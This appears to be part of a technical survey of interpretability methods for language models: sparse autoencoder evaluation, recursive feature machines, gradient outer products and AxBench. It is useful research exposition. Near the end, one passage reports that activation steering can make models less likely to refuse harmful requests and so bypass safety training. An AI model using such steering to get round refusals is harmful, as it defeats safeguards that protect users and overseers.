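They trained these and ordinary SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features each. The handicapped versions came close to the ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a few features. On causal editing, which means changing one fact about a subject (such as the country a city is in) without changing others, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

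The near-ties on interpretability and editing came from the soft-frozen decoder, which can still change enough in training to learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any given direction perpendicular to that point. That is a high similarity in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular.

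The fully frozen versions captured only 58–60% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary JumpReLU SAE and 79% for its soft-frozen version. They also scored lower on causal editing, at about 0.57 to 0.63, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE. Only about 30% of the features with a frozen encoder had interpretability scores above 0.7.

Detection was the exception, as a BatchTopK SAE with a frozen decoder and 225 active features per token scored 0.70 using the single best feature for each concept, the same as the ordinary SAE. The encoder detects the concepts and was still trained, which makes this result less surprising. But the version with a frozen encoder still scored 0.65, where guessing would score 0.50. In a dictionary of more than 70,000 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so a good score for the best one is weak evidence that training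 found that concept.

Korznikov's team also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. They made each 100-dimensional activation by adding together about 20 directions from a list of 3,200 random ones, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE captured about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all from among the most common, while TopK recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions, and how many of the true ones it misses depends on its design.

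Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of the method. Their baselines set a minimum standard that new SAEs should beat.

### Disagreement between training runs

If a model had one true set of features and SAEs found it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

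By this measure, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with about 131,000 each on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the others. Many of the unmatched features had clear labels, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run misses features worth having. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete list of the features a model really uses.

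Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and found features to be more consistent across runs, using a looser test that compared only decoder directions. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing these unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, whereas removing a quarter as many stable features did much more damage. Unstable features tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

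The individual unstable features changed direction from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space, so they were not pure noise. Several concepts may share a few dimensions that each run divides differently, just as two people can describe the same tabletop with different pairs of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true directions lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This supports the claim that the region can be real even when the individual directions within it are arbitrary, which is weaker than the original hope for SAEs.

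Checking features for stability also reveals a failure that their labels don't. When Gerasimov's team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many features received high interpretability scores even though the model had learned nothing, but very few of them reappeared across runs.

Training on more data makes SAE features more stable, up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matching features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. The small SAEs already reconstructed the activations almost as well as the large one, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the features have stabilized. In Gerasimov's main experiment, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% even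 after 10 billion tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

One proposed remedy is weight regularisation. Jedryszek and Crook added a loss term that penalises large weights, and tested it on TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Among live features, the share that matched across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The share of outputs successfully steered, as scored by a judge model, rose from 6.3% to 13.0%.

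Both gains are smaller than they look. The penalty eliminated about 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the SAE used for steering. The number of matching features therefore rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, while thousands of other features disappeared. The steering figure leaves out 115 of the 300 sampled features because they had no valid label. If those count as failures, the success rate is 8.0%, not far above the original 6.3%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not test this by training a small SAE without the penalty.

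### Splitting and absorption

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting. It becomes a problem when the general feature disappears. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. The larger SAE then has no feature for punctuation in general, even if the model itself uses that category.

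Absorption is harder to notice. The general feature remains, but it stops responding in cases that a more specific feature covers. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), a feature for female names responds to "Mary" and "Jane" but not to "Lily", which has its own feature.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose every female name adds (1, 0) to the activation and "Lily" also adds (0, 1), so that "Mary" gives (1, 0) and "Lily" gives (1, 1). The natural dictionary has decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so "Lily" activates both features and the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. An alternative dictionary uses (1, 0) for every female name except "Lily", and (1, 1) for "Lily" alone. It reconstructs both activations equally well, but "Lily" activates only one feature, and the penalty falls to the length of (1, 1), about 1.41. A TopK SAE has a similar incentive, because the alternative leaves one more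 of its k active features available to represent something else. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives the general result for two features at right angles, which Chanin and colleagues derived.

Absorption also makes a feature's encoder and decoder directions differ. To respond to "Mary" and ignore "Lily", the general feature needs an encoder direction along (1, −1), while its decoder direction remains along (1, 0). Adding the decoder direction to an activation still makes it look more like a female name, but a detector that relies on the feature will miss every "Lily", even if the feature is labeled "female names".

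In the largest set of SAEs that the survey describes, average absorption rates reached about 0.35, and they increased with dictionary size and sparsity. Researchers measured these rates against the directions of trained probes, so if the model itself handles "Lily" separately from other names, an SAE that does the same would count as faulty even though it describes the model correctly. Proposed fixes include *C²R* (2026), which penalizes spreading one concept over several features.

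Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a more general defence of SAEs. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of directions from one fixed set, which they call atomic features. They prove that an SAE too small to hold the whole set will still recover genuine members of it, starting with the most common, if its sparsity is set appropriately. Combining a tree and a sidewalk into one "tree by a sidewalk" feature, for instance, would save a dictionary entry, but describing a tree on its own would then need a second feature to cancel the sidewalk, so separate features are better.

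On this theory, SAEs can differ from one another and still all be finding real features. The theory also makes predictions, which Peng's team tested with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into vectors for search and comparison:

- Features in a small SAE should persist in larger ones. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five of the larger sizes.
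- SAEs trained on different kinds of text should share features. Pairs of SAEs shared 26–59%, while principal component analysis mostly gave 0% and at most 15%.
- General features that disappear through splitting should return in a large enough SAE. For three hierarchies, including geography and biological species, the two largest sizes recovered every level best, and some general features did disappear and then come back.

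These results are evidence against the view that larger SAEs only split concepts into ever smaller pieces. They do not settle whether atomic features exist, since common directions might persist for another reason, and the tests did not examine whether the models use the features. Both models produce a single vector for a whole text, so the results may not apply to the residual stream of a model that generates text.

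Critics and defenders agree that SAEs find common features more reliably than rare ones. Korznikov's SAEs recovered mainly the most common artificial directions, and Gerasimov's stable features were active more than twice as often as the unstable ones. The larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet also had features for rarer concepts. So although SAEs can find concepts that nobody named in advance, they do this least reliably when the concepts are rare.

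### Labels and the effects of steering

Steering with a feature may have unexpected effects even when the feature is stable and its label is accurate. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that the usual check, steering with one feature at one strength, is too narrow. They varied the strength, steered with several features together, and compared the results with random directions.

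One feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because the passages that activated it most included phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and sampled 96 answers at each strength:

| Steering strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
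| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Adding the feature made disclaimers rarer, although its label suggested they would stay at least as common. At +500, the model began to talk about being "deep in contemplation". However, most of these answers were repetitive, and only 12 of the 96 met the study's standard for intact text, compared with 89 without steering. Some of the change may therefore be a sign that the model was breaking down.

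A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B-it gave cleaner evidence. Subtracting it at a strength of 200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as its label would suggest, and left 88.9% of the answers intact. But it also raised the share of answers written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, which could not be predicted from the label.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted three Qwen features with labels about philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left a recipe for tomato soup intact, but subtracting all three together sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe and filled with meaningless codes. This kind of damage appeared in 7 of 72 outputs across six prompts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they used random directions that disturbed the activations by a similar amount. Five other sets of three features produced none in 360 outputs.

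Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features for further cases in which the model switched coherently between manners of speaking. They found none, partly because the text was usually damaged before the strength was high enough to change the model's manner. The study therefore shows that labels can mislead in this way, but not how often they do.

Jedryszek and Crook's experiment covers a broader sample of features. In their ordinary SAE, a feature's interpretability score correlated only weakly (0.06) with its success in steering, and weight regularisation raised the correlation to 0.14. The quality of a feature's label therefore barely predicted whether it would steer well, at least in that very small model. Other researchers have proposed labelling features by how they change the model's output, which would test the decoder direction as well as the encoder.

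## Recursive feature machines

Difference of means and linear probes both fail when the average activation is the same with and without a concept. A recursive feature machine (RFM) can still work because it trains a non-linear predictor on the labelled activations. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) introduced RFMs in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* so that kernel machines, a simple type of predictor, could learn which directions in their input matter, as neural networks do. They tested RFMs on tabular data, and *Science* published the work in 2024. Researchers later applied RFMs to language models.

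### Kernel ridge regression

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The Laplace kernel is

K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖ / L).

The kernel equals 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth L. With L = 1, two inputs have a similarity of 0.37 when they are one unit apart and 0.05 when they are three units apart.

A kernel predictor keeps all its training inputs x₁, …, xₙ. Its prediction for a new input z is a weighted sum of the similarities between z and each of them:

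f(z) = α₁K(z, x₁) + … + αₙK(z, xₙ).

Kernel ridge regression finds the weights α by solving one set of linear equations, which gives α = (K + ρI)⁻¹y. The vector y lists the training labels, K is the table of similarities between every pair of training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The number ρ, called the ridge, controls how closely the predictor fits the labels.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with label 0 at x = 0 and label 1 at x = 1. With L = 1 and no ridge, the weights are −0.43 and 1.16, and the predictor returns exactly 0 and 1 at the two training points and 0.44 halfway between them. A ridge of 0.1 changes the predictions at the training points to 0.03 and 0.90. This makes the predictor less accurate on the training data but keeps it from fitting every error in the labels.

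Kernel predictors can learn nonlinear functions, but an ordinary kernel weights every direction equally. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions. If a concept depends on only one or two of them, nearly all of the distance between two activations is unrelated to the concept, and so is the similarity the kernel computes from it. An RFM addresses this by changing how the kernel measures distance.

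### Reshaping distances with gradients

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the prediction changes as each entry of the input changes. The outer product of a vector g with itself, ggᵀ, is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢgⱼ. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is the mean of these matrices over the training inputs:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

For example, if the gradient is (3, 1) at one input and (3, −1) at another, the outer products are [[9, 3], [3, 1]] and [[9, −3], [−3, 1]], and their average, the AGOP, is [[9, 0], [0, 1]]. As *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) explains, a diagonal entry gives the average squared gradient for one input coordinate, and an off-diagonal entry compares the gradients for two. Here the predictor is three times as sensitive to the first coordinate as to the second, and the off-diagonal entries are 0 because the two gradients have the same sign at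 one input and opposite signs at the other.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is how much the matrix stretches it. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) note in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that uᵀMu equals the average of (∇f·u)² for any direction u. The top eigenvector of the AGOP is therefore the direction in which a small step changes the prediction most, on average. Here it is (1, 0), with an eigenvalue of 9.

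To find a concept's direction at one layer of a language model, the steps are:

1. Label a set of prompts as having the concept or not, and record the activation at the last token of each.
2. Set M to the identity matrix, which leaves distances unchanged.
3. Fit kernel ridge regression to the labels, measuring the distance between x and z as the square root of (x − z)ᵀM(x − z).
4. Compute the predictor's AGOP and make it the new M.
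5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times.
6. Take the top eigenvector of the final M.
7. Fix its sign. A vector and its negative are equally good eigenvectors, so choose the one along which the activations' positions correlate positively with the labels.

With M = [[9, 0], [0, 1]], two inputs one unit apart along the first axis become three units apart, while distances along the second axis stay the same. The next predictor therefore distinguishes inputs more sharply along the first axis, which can raise its sensitivity there further. This feedback lets an RFM concentrate on a few relevant directions out of thousands, but it can also reinforce a confound if the first predictor relies on one.

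In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) ran eight RFM rounds at each layer of several language models. They tried six bandwidths and five ridge penalties, and chose among them using up to 256 held-out examples. Unlike some contrastive methods, an RFM doesn't need matched pairs of prompts. It can also learn from graded labels, such as review scores from 1 to 5.

### When the concept is linear

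If the predictor is a linear function, f(x) = w·x, its gradient is w at every input. The AGOP is then wwᵀ, whose only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue points along w, so the RFM returns w.

In the two-dimensional example from the section on difference of means, the best linear classifier was w = (1, −0.8). Its AGOP is [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 0.64]], whose top eigenvector, (0.78, −0.62), has the same direction as the linear probe. The RFM thus finds what that section called the filter, rather than the pattern found by difference of means. An RFM therefore has no built-in advantage over a probe for a linear concept, and its direction has the same drawback for steering as the probe's.

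In linear ridge regression with equal numbers of +1 and −1 labels, the weights approach a multiple of Σyᵢxᵢ as the ridge penalty grows, which is proportional to the difference of means. The gradients of a Laplace-kernel predictor behave the same way if the activations are all about equally far apart, as points in thousands of dimensions often are. The direction for a linear concept may therefore lie anywhere between the probe direction and the difference of means, depending on the settings.

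### When the averages coincide

Now suppose the label is the product of two entries, y = x₁x₂, where each entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is +1 when the entries agree and −1 when they differ. A predictor that has learned this function has the gradient (x₂, x₁):

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Label | Gradient | Outer product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | (1, 1) | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | (−1, −1) | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] |
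| (1, −1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (1, −1) | [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] |

The average input is (0, 0) for both labels, so neither difference of means nor a linear probe finds a useful direction. But the four gradient outer products average to the 2×2 identity matrix. If the input has thousands of other entries that don't affect the label, the AGOP is zero for all of them, so it identifies exactly the plane of x₁ and x₂.

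However, every direction in that plane has an eigenvalue of 1, so the AGOP doesn't distinguish between them. With real data, small chance differences make the eigenvalues slightly unequal, so the top eigenvector is an arbitrary direction in the plane. The sign rule doesn't help either, because no direction in the plane correlates with the label.

This is enough for detection, as long as the detector uses two eigenvectors and a non-linear predictor, but it isn't enough for steering. Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises the product when x₂ is 1 and lowers it when x₂ is −1, and every other fixed vector has the same problem. A better method of extracting directions wouldn't solve this, because the step that raises the product depends on the input.

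The pure product x₁x₂ is an extreme case. If we add 0.5x₁ to it, the label becomes x₁x₂ + 0.5x₁, the gradient is (x₂ + 0.5, x₁), and the AGOP is [[1.25, 0], [0, 1]]. The top eigenvector is (1, 0), with a positive sign because x₁ correlates positively with the label. Steering along this direction raises the label by 0.5 per unit on average, but lowers the label when x₂ is −1.

RFMs can solve the product problem in practice. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) gave each example 50 entries and labelled it by the sign of the product of the relevant ones. An RFM identified two relevant entries using 500 examples, three using 5,000 and four using 50,000.

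In *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) proved a more general result for inputs made of +1s and −1s. They assumed the label depends on the input only through a few directions, each spread over many entries. (This excludes x₁x₂ itself but allows the same product along two spread-out directions.) Suppose the label is a polynomial of degree 4 whose degree-2 part involves all the relevant directions. In d dimensions, predicting the label accurately takes on the order of d⁴ examples, but the top eigenvectors of the AGOP recover the relevant directions from slightly more than d². This holds after a single fit, before any reshaping of distances, so an RFM can find the right directions while its predictions are still poor.

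The theorem doesn't cover how researchers use RFMs on language models. It requires more examples than dimensions, but a typical experiment has a few hundred prompts and thousands of dimensions.

Two predictors can also agree almost perfectly and still have completely different top AGOP eigenvectors. Tansley et al. give the example of (1/n)cos(n²x₁) + x₂. With n = 100, this function never differs from x₂ by more than 0.01, but its ripples are so steep that the AGOP's entry for x₁ is about 5,000, compared with 1 for x₂. Kernel ridge regression discourages steep ripples, so a case this extreme is unlikely, but high accuracy alone doesn't show that an RFM's direction is right.

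### The neural feature ansatz

Long before RFMs, statisticians averaged gradient outer products to find the few directions that matter in a regression. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that neural networks do something similar when they learn. Their hypothesis, the neural feature ansatz, connects directions in activations to the weights.

For a layer with weight matrix W, the matrix WᵀW describes how strongly the layer responds to each direction in its input, since ‖Wh‖² = hᵀWᵀWh. In the toy layer from the first section, the rows of the first matrix were (1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), so WᵀW is

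[[1, 1, 0], [1, 2, −1], [0, −1, 1]].

The eigenvectors of WᵀW are (1, 2, −1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, −1), with eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0. W multiplies the length of a vector along the first by √3, preserves the length of a vector along the second, and maps any vector along the third to zero, which is why steering along (1, −1, −1) had no effect on the neurons. This calculation requires only the weights and no data.

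The ansatz is that, in a trained network,

WᵀW ∝ (AGOP)^s

for some power s. The AGOP here uses the gradients of the network's output with respect to the layer's input. In other words, a layer amplifies the directions that most affect the output. An RFM imitates this by using the AGOP of its own predictor to stretch its input space.

To test the ansatz, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks. After training, the median correlation between WᵀW and the AGOP was above 0.85. The trained WᵀW was consistently less correlated with its value before training, especially beyond the first layer. In networks that classified photographs of faces, the first-layer correlation between WᵀW and the AGOP was between 0.97 and 0.998 on four tasks, such as detecting smiles or neckties.

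One of their experiments also tested whether the AGOP identifies what a network relies on. A network detected lipstick in photographs with about 91% accuracy, but the largest diagonal entries of its AGOP were for pixels around the eyes. When they replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.7 points. Replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points, to slightly above chance, which showed that the network was relying on a confound, as the AGOP had indicated.

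Later work explains some of the agreement. *Feature learning as alignment* (Beaglehole and Mitliagkas, 2024) traces the correlation to an alignment that gradient descent produces between the weights and the derivatives at each layer, and proves that it arises in certain high-dimensional settings. Tansley and colleagues prove that the ansatz holds exactly, with power s = 1/L, for networks of L linear layers whose starting weights are suitably balanced. With unbalanced starting weights, it holds in the limit of long training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The right power therefore depends on depth, and a square root is right only for two layers.

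### Where the ansatz fails

A network with non-linear layers can violate the ansatz even when it computes its target function exactly. Tansley and colleagues consider the function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), where each input is equally likely to be positive or negative. The smallest network that computes it has one neuron per input, so WᵀW is the identity matrix. But both neurons are active at the same time on a quarter of the inputs, so the AGOP is ¼[[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Its eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and no positive power makes them equal, so no such power of the AGOP is proportional to WᵀW.

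This rules out exact proportionality in general, but the deviation is small. The cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.89, and replacing the AGOP with its square root raises it to 0.97.

Boix-Adsera's team built a case where WᵀW and the AGOP match much less closely. Their label was 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but about one in 100,000 examples were the same input, (1, 1, 0, 0). The gradient at that input is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so the AGOP almost entirely reflects x₁ and x₂. But the network needs large weights for x₃ and x₄ to fit the rare examples. After training, the cosine similarity between WᵀW and the AGOP was below 0.07.

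Although this dataset is artificial, the same problem can occur with other datasets. An AGOP averages over data, so it can miss something the weights handle if the data rarely contain it. For example, a language model's weights may support behaviour that hardly shows up in the AGOP for ordinary text.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues propose a replacement that they can prove, the Features at Convergence Theorem (FACT). Suppose training minimises the average loss plus a weight-decay penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖². Once training has converged, the derivative with respect to W is zero:

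λW + (1/n) Σ gᵢhᵢᵀ = 0.

Here hᵢ is the layer's input on example i, and gᵢ is the derivative of that example's loss with respect to the layer's output, Whᵢ. Multiplying on the left by Wᵀ turns each gᵢ into Wᵀgᵢ, which by the chain rule is the derivative of the loss with respect to hᵢ, written ∇ₕℓᵢ. Rearranging gives

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ (∇ₕℓᵢ)hᵢᵀ.

The formula applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, and it has no exponent to choose. On the dataset where the ansatz failed, the two sides of the formula had a cosine similarity of 0.994. In five-layer networks trained on standard image datasets, they also generally agreed better than WᵀW and the AGOP did.

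The theorem requires weight decay and describes only the end of training. On one image dataset, the formula's two sides were weakly correlated for most of training, and then the correlation rose sharply. The AGOP may therefore remain the better guide to how a network's features develop.

The choice between the AGOP and FACT seems to make little difference to an RFM's accuracy. Across 120 tabular datasets, RFMs averaged 85.1% accuracy with the AGOP and 85.2% with FACT, compared with 83.7% for a Laplace kernel that doesn't reshape distances. Both versions also learned to add numbers modulo 61 with perfect test accuracy, but with different matrices. Two equally accurate predictors can therefore differ in which directions are important, just as two SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well with different features.

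The ansatz relates a network's weights to that network's own gradients. When researchers apply an RFM to a language model's activations, they instead use the gradients of a separate kernel predictor trained to recognise one concept. This limits what the ansatz can show about the language model. The resulting direction, like a probe's, shows only what helps to predict the label.

### Detecting concepts in language models

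Beaglehole's team published a later version of their language-model work in *Science* in February 2026, as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on one graphics processor. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives the example of "conspiracy theorist", for which the researchers would use 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 about other things. This is about as much data as the larger difference-of-means experiments used, and far less than an SAE needs.

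At each layer of a model, the detector uses an RFM to find one or more directions and projects the activation onto each one. Another RFM or a linear regression then uses the projections from all layers to predict whether the concept is present.

The 2025 text, whose figures the *Science* version may have revised, compares this detector with simpler ones on HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and made-up answers. The predictors learned from question-answering examples, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. A second test applied the directions they had learned to hallucinations in more general responses. The table gives the percentage of correct classifications when the same method both supplied the directions and combined the layers:

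| Method | Questions, best layer | Questions, all layers | General responses, best layer | General responses, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 91.6 | 93.8 | 82.0 | 83.7 |
| Logistic regression | 92.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 |
| Linear regression | 92.0 | 92.9 | 78.6 | 84.0 |

On the question-answering test, the RFM had the worst score with a single layer and the best with all layers combined. Its lead over logistic regression was 0.3 points, or about six answers in a test set of about 2,000, which could easily be due to chance. Its lead over linear regression was about 18 answers, which is more likely to be real but still small. Combining layers raised the RFM's score by 2.2 points, more than the choice of method did.

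These margins suggest that, on this benchmark, the difference between correct and made-up answers is almost entirely linear. In that case, an RFM improves little on a probe, as the example of a linear concept showed. All three methods did far better than prompting a language model directly, which classified 60.0% of the answers correctly with Llama-3.1-8B and 65.2% with the much larger GPT-4o. But the predictors were trained on almost 4,000 labelled examples, and some of what they learned may be specific to how the benchmark's made-up answers were written.

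The test on general responses is informative because its examples differ in kind from the training examples. With a single layer, the RFM beat linear regression by 3.4 points and logistic regression by 11. The F1 score, which falls when a detector misses hallucinations or raises false alarms, was 0.67 for the RFM and 0.24 for logistic regression. With all layers combined, however, linear regression did slightly better than the RFM. The best result, 84.6%, came from using linear regression to combine RFM directions. The transfer was only partial, since the final predictors used validation examples from the new set.

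Some of the gap may come from tuning. Beaglehole and colleagues tuned the RFM's bandwidth and ridge parameter and tried 11 ridge values for linear regression, but they mostly used the software's default settings for logistic regression.

Results on other benchmarks were mixed. For harmful requests to AI agents, the RFM was the best single-layer method on Llama-3.3-70B, with an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for logistic regression and 0.67 for linear regression. For toxic messages, it was the worst of the three on Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 0.57, compared with 0.65 for linear regression. A specialised toxicity detector scored 0.77, higher than every general method on every model.

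Across three benchmarks for harmful, toxic and untruthful text and three language models, the best activation-based detector included an RFM in seven of nine cases. Four of the eight main combinations of methods included an RFM, so we would expect four or five such wins if all the combinations were equally good. The winning combination varied from case to case. RFMs seem to be at least as good as linear probes overall, and sometimes much better with a single layer, but the evidence doesn't show that detecting concepts usually requires a non-linear predictor. Hsu and colleagues also found RFM directions reliable for detection across 11 tasks.

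### Steering, languages and combined concepts

Beaglehole's team steer a model by adding each layer's top eigenvector to the activations of every token, usually at all layers at once. In the 2025 paper, they tested five ways of finding the directions by having models rewrite Python programs in JavaScript. GPT-4o judged the translations and rated those from RFM directions highest overall. Linear and logistic regression also did better than difference of means and PCA, and PCA produced no valid translations. The researchers ran 15 of the programs that received full marks, and 14 worked and passed at least five test cases.

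The advantage did not extend to translation between human languages, where all five methods succeeded with similar ratings. A harder test was to distinguish between two people called Newton. The model was steered towards the American football player Cam Newton and asked what Newton was known for. With RFM directions, it described his football career. With PCA directions, it called him a basketball champion, and with linear regression, it credited him with both the laws of motion and the invention of baseball. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often such results occur. The *Science* version tested 512 concepts, which allows a much better comparison of steering methods.

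It is surprising that steering with these directions can make a model translate. English and Chinese are easy to tell apart because they use different characters, and a direction that separates them need not turn one into the other. The training prompts may partly explain the result. Each contains a half-finished translation for the model to complete, so the activation at the last token probably reflects the language the model is about to write in, as well as the language it has just read.

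According to UC San Diego's account of the *Science* paper, steering with the method worked in Chinese and Hindi as well as English. This suggests that the method does not depend on English vocabulary, but it does not show that one direction works for all three languages.

Directions for different concepts can be added together. To get dishonest answers in verse, for example, the researchers multiplied the poetry direction by 1.2 and the dishonesty direction by 1.0 at each layer, added them, and steered with the sum at a strength of 0.4. They report that earlier attempts to combine concepts at the same layer had failed. For their own method, they show only a handful of sample outputs. They give no success rate and did not test whether directions from difference of means would combine equally well.

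Graded labels allowed finer control. The team trained an RFM to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews from activations, then steered two models as they reviewed 100 invented items. Changing the steering strength moved the average rating smoothly between the lowest and highest scores, and the models also wrote moderately good and moderately bad reviews. Linear regression can also use graded labels, but difference of means requires first sorting the reviews into two groups.

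The *Science* paper also reports that steering can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so the method can bypass safety training as well as detect harmful content. Because both uses require access to the model's activations, the researchers could test only open models, not closed commercial ones such as Claude. UC San Diego quotes them as finding that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable" among the models tested.

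## AxBench: sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Templeton and colleagues compared SAE features with difference of means on only seven examples, all cases where the feature had already worked. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers. Difference of means beat SAEs at detection and steering, and telling the model to include the concept steered it better than any direction tested. Later work disputes how much of the SAEs' poor result is due to the SAEs themselves.

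### Concepts and synthetic texts

The models are the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, at layers 10 and 20, and Gemma-2-9B, at layers 20 and 31. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, covers these layers, and its features already had labels written by language models. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels per layer and used them as the concepts. For each one they made 144 training texts, half with the concept and half without, and a separate test set:

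1. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, decided whether the concept belonged to ordinary text, code or mathematics.
2. For the positive examples, GPT-4o-mini answered instructions of that genre and worked the concept into each answer.
3. For the negative examples, the Gemma model answered instructions from all three genres (70% text, 15% code, 15% mathematics) without being told about the concept.
4. For the test set only, GPT-4o-mini also wrote hard negatives, which use a related word in another sense. If the concept were riverbanks, a hard negative could mention a bank that lends money.

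Each text cost less than $0.00006, so a researcher can add a new concept for about a cent.

This procedure leaves two confounds in the training texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so the difference of means may include a difference in writing style. And if the concept is about code, all the positive texts answer coding instructions but only 15% of the negative ones do, so the direction may partly represent code in general. The hard negatives penalise a detector that relies on GPT-4o-mini's style, but nothing comparable corrects a steering direction.

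### Scoring detection and steering

A detector scores every token in a text for a concept, and the highest token score becomes the text's score. A text that mentions a bridge once can therefore score as high as one that is about the bridge throughout. Wu and colleagues report the AUROC of these text scores.

For steering, Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a standard set of user requests, and generated answers at several strengths. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three counts: how well it incorporates the concept (c), how well it responds to the instruction (i), and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

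3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is zero if any rating is zero. They used five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to measure the result.

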